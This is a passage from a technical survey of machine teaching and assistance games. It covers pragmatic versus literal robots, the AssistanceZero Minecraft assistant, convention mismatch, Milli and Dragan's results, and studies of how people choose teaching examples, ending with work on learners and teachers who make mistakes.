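Even if the human knows the goal, a robot that interprets actions literally may not learn it. In the block game, every placement that suits the wide shape also suits the tall one, so a learner that only discards contradicted hypotheses can never be sure the human wants the wide shape. In teaching theory, this means the wide shape has no teaching set. The literal robot does slightly better because it considers how likely each placement was, and it gains about 0.20 bits on average when *b* is 0.25. The pragmatic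 robot, watching a fully rational pedagogic human, gains 0.81 bits, which removes all its uncertainty.

Like a learner in preference-based teaching, the pragmatic robot in effect applies a preference, here for the wide shape whenever both shapes fit. But the human and the robot don't have to agree on this preference beforehand, because each can derive it from the rewards and their shared model of a literal human.

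### Few signals, and some of them expensive

The counting bound still applies. A human who chooses from *k* actions at each step can distinguish at most *k*ⁿ goals in *n* steps, however the robot interprets the actions. The robot may also be unable to tell some goals apart because they lead to the same choices in every available situation.

A penalty on an action can make it not worth using as a signal. Suppose that in the block game the human loses *c* points by lifting a block on top, while the robot loses nothing by doing so. If the human keeps signalling, they lose *c* whenever they want the tall shape, which happens three quarters of the time if *b* is 0.25. The average score is then 2 − 0.75*c*. Without signals, the human always starts at the side and the robot always finishes the tall shape, for an average of 1.5. If *c* is more than two thirds of a point, the best pair of strategies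 involves no signalling, and a human who wants the wide shape never gets it.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. If all plans were equally likely, even a person who could choose freely among 20,000 actions at every step would need at least 93 actions to single one out. But real houses have a regular structure, so the assistant can often guess a wall or a roof from a few blocks.

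Laidlaw and colleagues build a model of how people play from 18 recorded building sessions by five people, who had a human assistant in half of the sessions. They hold that model fixed and train the assistant to respond to it, instead of computing a joint equilibrium. The assistant predicts the plan and the person's next action, then searches through possible moves. With the simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179.

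Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

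A correction like this both repairs the house and gives the assistant information about the plan. But because the model of the human is fixed, the simulated person never changes strategy in response to what the assistant can learn. The assistant can therefore learn to rely only on teaching that was already present in the habits of the five people who were recorded.

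## What happens when the human and the robot do not share the same assumptions?

An assistant that has learned from five people's habits can help other people only to the extent that their habits are similar to those five people's. Any robot that learns from a person relies on assumptions about how people act, and the person teaching it relies on assumptions about how it will interpret those actions. If these assumptions don't match, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from correct examples.

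### Two conventions that work equally well

Suppose a person asks a robot for objects using a red and a blue button, and each button can stand for either colour of object. If the robot has learned one convention and the person uses the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time. *NestRL* (2026) treats each equilibrium of a cooperative game as a convention. A robot that finds only one equilibrium in training may therefore fail with a person who already follows an incompatible one.

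It doesn't always help for the robot to adapt to the person, since the person may be adapting too. If both change their reading of the buttons after every failure, they change at the same time and fail again. *NestRL* warns that play can oscillate or drift when the robot treats the person as fixed. It proposes a robot that predicts how the person will adapt and steers both of them towards one convention.

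Training with many simulated partners helps only if those partners cover the conventions that people use. In the simple game studied in *ConventionPlay* (2026), some conventions had more possible actions than others, so training produced a very uneven mix of partners. When tested with partners spread evenly over the conventions, an agent trained on a rebalanced mix scored up to 40% higher than one trained on the original mix. Real people may favor some conventions over others, in which case an even mix would not be the best one to train on.

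Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people for training their house-building assistant. Two simply maximised reward. These two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted real people's actions badly. If the published scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the better of the two gave the action a person actually took a typical probability of about 1 in 900, compared with about 1 in 7 for the model the researchers chose, which combines imitation of recorded people with planning. The researchers trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others, and the models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants.

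A human and an assistant can also reach agreement through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact for *T* rounds. In each round, the human sees what they currently want and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both see a reward between 0 and 1.

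In their solution, the human works out a good joint plan, acts as if the assistant already followed it, and rarely changes it. The assistant tries out responses to each human action separately and favours those that earn the most. Since only one side does most of the adapting, the two don't keep missing each other. With "best" standing for the total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that

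total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) · best − (a term that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4))

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about computation.

The second term, divided by the number of rounds *T*, is the average shortfall, which shrinks as *T*^(−1/4). If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code, in which a series of human actions spells out a new strategy for the assistant, it shrinks as *T*^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the shortfall down to 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds without the code and 100 with it. Nobody knows yet whether a pair can match the faster rate without a prior agreement. Both results assume that the assistant sees the reward after each round and that the human follows the prescribed algorithm, and both assumptions may fail for a household robot.

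### Is it safer to take people literally?

Even when teaching relies on no arbitrary convention, the robot may not know whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse for the robot to take a teacher literally or to treat an ordinary person as a teacher.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk past a lawn to learn whether the robot may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show this. If the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, lowers its belief that the grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, lowers it to zero. The literal robot's belief moves in the right direction but not far enough if the person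 was teaching, and the pragmatic robot is too certain, and may be wrong, if the person was just walking.

Let *U*(*H*, *R*) be the payoff that human *H* and robot *R* share. *H*₀ and *R*₀ are the literal human and robot, *H*₁ is the pedagogic human and *R*₁ the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan prove that in every game with a shared payoff

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁)

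Each step follows from a definition:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with that human.
2. The pedagogic human adjusts to the literal robot, so with that robot they do at least as well as a literal human. They don't have to adjust perfectly, only without making things worse.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that human.

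The chain therefore implies that a literal robot with a pedagogic human scores at least as much as a pragmatic robot with a literal human.

The block game from the previous section gives numbers for all four pairs. The robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in the wide shape, and here neither side makes mistakes:

| Pair | Points if the human wants the wide shape | Points if the human wants the tall shape | Average |
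|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The last row is low because a literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot takes that as a request for the wide shape.

A designer can choose the robot but not the human, so the theorem doesn't determine which robot to build. It shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, which in this game is 1.5 against the pragmatic robot's 1.25. But the pragmatic robot does better on average here if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

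### A test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Some of the 60 people in that experiment were only doing the task, while others were also teaching. Each robot had to pick the correct reward function from eight options.

As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both learned from people who were teaching, although that difference could be chance. The pragmatic robot did better only with simulated teachers who followed its model of teaching exactly. The researchers took that model from earlier work that had fitted it to human demonstrations, so a careless choice of model doesn't explain why the pragmatic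 robot did no better with real teachers.

Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30% of the teachers acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers could not identify.

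Giving the robot a better model of people didn't help either. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the demonstrations far better than a model of either one alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately.

Milli and Dragan use nine demonstrations to show that a model that predicts people's behaviour better need not infer their goals better. Of the three people who want goal A, two take route 1 and one takes route 2. Of the six who want goal B, two take route 2 and four take route 3. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the frequencies of routes 2 and 3 for goal B, so it predicts behaviour worse.

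Both models identify the goal from route 1 or route 3. After route 2, a robot that starts with even odds on A and B keeps them under the accurate model, but favours B by two to one under the less accurate one, which matches the mix of goals among the people who actually took that route. The less accurate model therefore gives the nine true goals a higher joint probability, 4/27 (about 0.15) compared with 1/8. The paper prints 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own tables give 4/27. The result also depends on the robot starting with the wrong odds, since B was twice as common as A. With the right starting odds, the robot would have done better with the accurate model.

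### The case for a robot that responds

Lazarski and Fisac draw a different conclusion from the same theory. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, even when its model of the person is inaccurate, and that this gives people more control over the outcome.

The table supports the claim that the pragmatic robot gives people more control. Only the pragmatic robot builds the wide shape, and a person can get the tall one from either robot by starting on top. The literal robot has a higher average with literal humans because it correctly guesses that most of them want the tall shape, but it builds the wrong shape for those who want the wide one. The pragmatic robot is therefore more useful to someone who has learned how it responds, though a typical person who hasn't will do better with the literal robot.

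Lazarski and Fisac also expect pragmatic robots to reduce the overconfidence of literal ones. The lawn is a counterexample, because the pragmatic robot becomes certain after seeing one walk and the literal robot doesn't. Lazarski and Fisac's evidence consists of proofs and calculations for the block game, whereas Milli and Dragan's includes human behaviour. Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human instead, by using simpler robots that people can more easily learn to teach.

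### How people choose examples

People who teach a machine seldom pick the examples that theory recommends. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) watched people teach a robot a threshold on a single scale and found three strategies. Some people began with clear-cut cases and worked towards the boundary, as a school curriculum moves from easy to hard. Khan and colleagues explained this strategy as an effort to keep the learner's expected error low after every example, whereas the teaching dimension is only the number of examples needed to finish teaching.

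In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) asked people to teach a robot which car prices were acceptable, using as few examples as possible. In one task, any price up to $19,000 was acceptable, and the instructions explained that the robot was looking for a threshold. Two examples are enough to teach it: $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. Of 38 people, 12 taught the threshold with two examples, 11 gave more than they needed, and 15 stopped before their examples determined it. In the other task, the acceptable prices formed a range, which takes four examples to teach. Of 37 people, 12 taught it with four and 22 stopped too early.

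Their comments showed mistaken ideas about the robot. Some people added a typical price from the middle of the range because they thought the robot needed one. Others gave a lowest and a highest acceptable price even though the robot was looking for a single threshold. One person in a pilot gave the four ideal examples and then labelled every acceptable price.

Advice helps people teach better, within limits. After Suh and colleagues showed some people an ideal set of examples for a different price, more of them taught optimally. In the range task, a step-by-step explanation of how examples rule out possibilities worked better than the example sets, which some people just imitated.

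Cakmak and Thomaz report a similar pattern for rules made of conditions, with ten people in each group. Without advice, people taught much better than random selection but not optimally, and most began with a positive example. The advice, which followed the same procedure as the vacuuming lesson, helped mainly with the second positive example. With the negative examples, most people lost track of which features they had already changed.

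### Teaching a learner that the teacher doesn't understand

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a Black-Box Learner*, drop the assumption that the teacher knows which hypotheses the learner considers. They show that without this knowledge, a teacher who never interacts with the learner can do no better than giving random examples. A teacher who can interact with the learner can efficiently find a set of examples that is provably not much larger than the smallest that would work.

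If the learner also considers intervals, the two-example threshold lesson can mislead it, but the teacher can correct the mistake by interacting with it. Suppose the learner prefers short intervals, so it concludes from the two examples that only point 637,204 is positive. If the teacher asks it to label the last point, it answers "negative". The teacher corrects this answer, and then only the interval from 637,204 to the end fits the examples. The lesson takes three examples and one test question, and the teacher never needs to find out that the learner was considering intervals.

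In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) apply the same idea to a learner that improves in small steps and describes examples using different features from the teacher's. The teacher gives the learner exams to estimate its current state, and they prove that the learner then learns faster than it would without a teacher. In *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022), the teacher chooses examples according to how much its own hypothesis and the learner's disagree. The teacher has to keep testing the learner throughout the lesson because its picture of the learner can go out of date, as happened with the family Mirenzi and Admoni describe.

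### Learners that make mistakes when they check

Most teaching theory also assumes that the learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits an example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners that sometimes get this wrong, as people and language models do. For instance, a learner might mistake 27 for a prime number and so keep the hypothesis "prime numbers" when it should discard it.

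Such mistakes can make a learner permanently discard the true hypothesis if it rejects hypotheses after one apparent contradiction. If it misjudges the true rule on one example in ten, it has only a 59% chance of keeping that rule through the five examples of the vacuuming lesson. Telle and colleagues propose a prudent learner that discards nothing, but counts how many examples each hypothesis seems to fit and picks the one with the highest count.

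They illustrate this with two hypotheses and two examples on which the hypotheses disagree. The learner misjudges each hypothesis 10% of the time on the first example and 20% of the time on the second. The teacher succeeds if the true hypothesis gets a strictly higher count:

- With only the second example, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.
- With only the first, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so a teacher who knows where the learner makes mistakes should prefer this one.
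- With both, it is about 89%.

A learner that discards hypotheses has an 81% chance of being left with only the true hypothesis if it sees just the first example, but a 71% chance if it sees both.

More examples can hurt the prudent learner even when its error rate is below one half and doesn't depend on which hypothesis it is checking, although Telle and colleagues state as a theorem that they never do. If the error rate on the second example is 40% instead of 20%, adding that example lowers the chance of success from 81% to about 75%. The prudent learner gives every example equal weight, so an unreliable check can cancel out a reliable one. To avoid this, it would have to give less weight to examples that it often misjudges.

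The teacher may want the learner to name the right rule or to apply a rule well, and these aims can conflict when the learner makes mistakes. A learner that often misapplies the true rule may do better with a simpler one that is almost right.

Telle and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. To measure its error rate on each check, they first asked it 20 times whether each of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides each number up to 1,000. Then they tried to teach it one of these divisors by showing it a number that, of the five, only that divisor divides, and asked it 100 times which divisor it was. When they chose numbers that the model rarely got wrong in the first test, it failed less than 10% of the time, and often never. With other numbers, it often failed more than half the time, and sometimes every time.

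The link between the model's mistakes in the test and in the lessons was weaker when a lesson needed two numbers, one divisible by several of the candidates and another to rule out the wrong ones, because the model then made more mistakes that had little to do with single divisions. Even in the simpler lessons, the link isn't surprising, because the lesson and the test required almost the same divisions. Stronger models make almost no mistakes on this task, so the experiment shows only that a teacher can measure such errors and plan around them.

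### A teacher who is unsure or wants something else

A teacher's mistakes can do more damage than a learner's, because the best examples lie where the teacher is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the positives begin at point 637,204 but the teacher thinks they begin at 640,000. This teacher would label 99.7% of random points correctly, but to teach the threshold, the teacher labels 639,999 negative and 640,000 positive. The first label is false, so the learner becomes certain of a threshold that mislabels 2,796 points.

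People are often unsure of what they value, and the person in Chan and colleagues' model has to try things to find out. An honest teacher can show only the examples they are sure of. If the teacher is sure only that the positives begin somewhere between 637,000 and 640,000, two true examples can narrow the choice to that range. Further questions won't reliably narrow it until the teacher knows more.

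A teacher may also know the target but not want the robot to learn it. Suppose two flatmates share the robot that carries coffee past a laptop. One would accept a detour of up to 4 seconds and the other up to 10, and the robot uses the average of the limits they teach it, which would be 7 if both taught honestly. The second flatmate can get the limit they want by accepting detours of up to 16 seconds during the lesson, because the average of 4 and 16 is 10. Every example they give is consistent with a limit of 16, so the robot can't tell from the lesson that their real limit is 10.

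Several guarantees lapse in these cases:

- A teaching set identifies the target only if its labels are true. One false label can rule the target out.
- Goldman and Mathias's criterion protects the learner from extra true examples but not from false ones.
- The best teacher never needs more examples than the best questioner needs questions, but only a teacher who knows the target can choose the best examples.
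- The middle step in Milli and Dragan's ranking fails if the human has a different payoff, since the human may then adjust to the literal robot in ways that make the robot's own score worse. The first and third steps still hold for the robot's payoff, because they depend only on the robot responding as well as it can.
- Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' results need a human who knows what they want in every round and shares the assistant's reward. The series of wants must also be fixed in advance. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning if it can change in response to play.

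The limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer still holds, since an answer carries no more information for being unreliable or dishonest.

### Teaching first and asking afterwards

One remedy for poor teaching is to let the person teach and then let the robot ask about whatever it still doesn't know. In Suh and colleagues' design, the person may first give as many examples as the teaching dimension, TD, which the robot can work out from its own class. The robot then asks questions until it is sure. Let *Q* be the number of questions it would need on its own, and let *B* be the part of *Q* that it spends searching for a first positive example. The worst cases are:

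| Who chooses the examples | The person gives an ideal set | The person gives at least one example from each positive region | The person gives nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | *Q* | *Q* | *Q* |
| The person | TD | no limit | no limit |
| The person, then the robot | TD | TD + *Q* − *B* | TD + *Q* |

If the teacher's examples don't help, the robot receives at most TD of them before it takes over. Since TD is never larger than *Q*, the total is at most twice what the robot would need alone. The middle column matters most for classes such as intervals, where *B* can make up nearly all of *Q*.

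This guarantee suits a learner that rules out only the hypotheses its examples contradict, because such a learner keeps asking until one hypothesis is left. A robot that took a single safe mug as proof that nothing is off limits would think it had finished learning and ask no questions.

In the car-price experiment, the robot on its own needed 14 questions for the threshold and 26 for the range. When people taught first, the averages were 6.6 and 13.1 examples, and everyone stayed within the limits of 16 and 30. Half the people in the threshold task and 39% in the range task taught optimally. These shares were higher than among people who taught without the robot's questions, partly because the robot stopped people once it had determined the answer. Of the people who began with an ideal set when teaching alone, 8 of 20 in the threshold task and 3 of 15 in the range task then added unnecessary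 examples.

Counting examples overstates the time saved, however. In the range task, people answered about 17 of the robot's questions a minute but came up with only about 3 examples a minute. Answering questions took 63 seconds and teaching alone took 56.5, so choosing good examples saved only 6.5 seconds.

The bound also assumes correct labels. Suh and colleagues excluded 59 of their 481 participants for giving at least one wrong label. People mislabelled 4% of the prices that the robot asked about and 2.2% of those they chose themselves. In the range task, only 20 people remained in the group that answered all 26 questions, compared with 37 in the group that taught alone, which suggests that many people make at least one mistake when answering a long series of questions. Some noticed their mistakes afterwards, so the researchers recommend showing people their earlier labels and letting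 them correct them.

Cakmak and Thomaz divided the work between teacher and learner according to what people did well. The teacher gave two positive examples that differed in every irrelevant feature, then pressed a button marked "Any questions?" to let the learner ask about the other features one at a time. All ten people taught the rule completely, using the fewest possible examples or close to it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people had found constant questions annoying and preferred to decide when the learner could ask.
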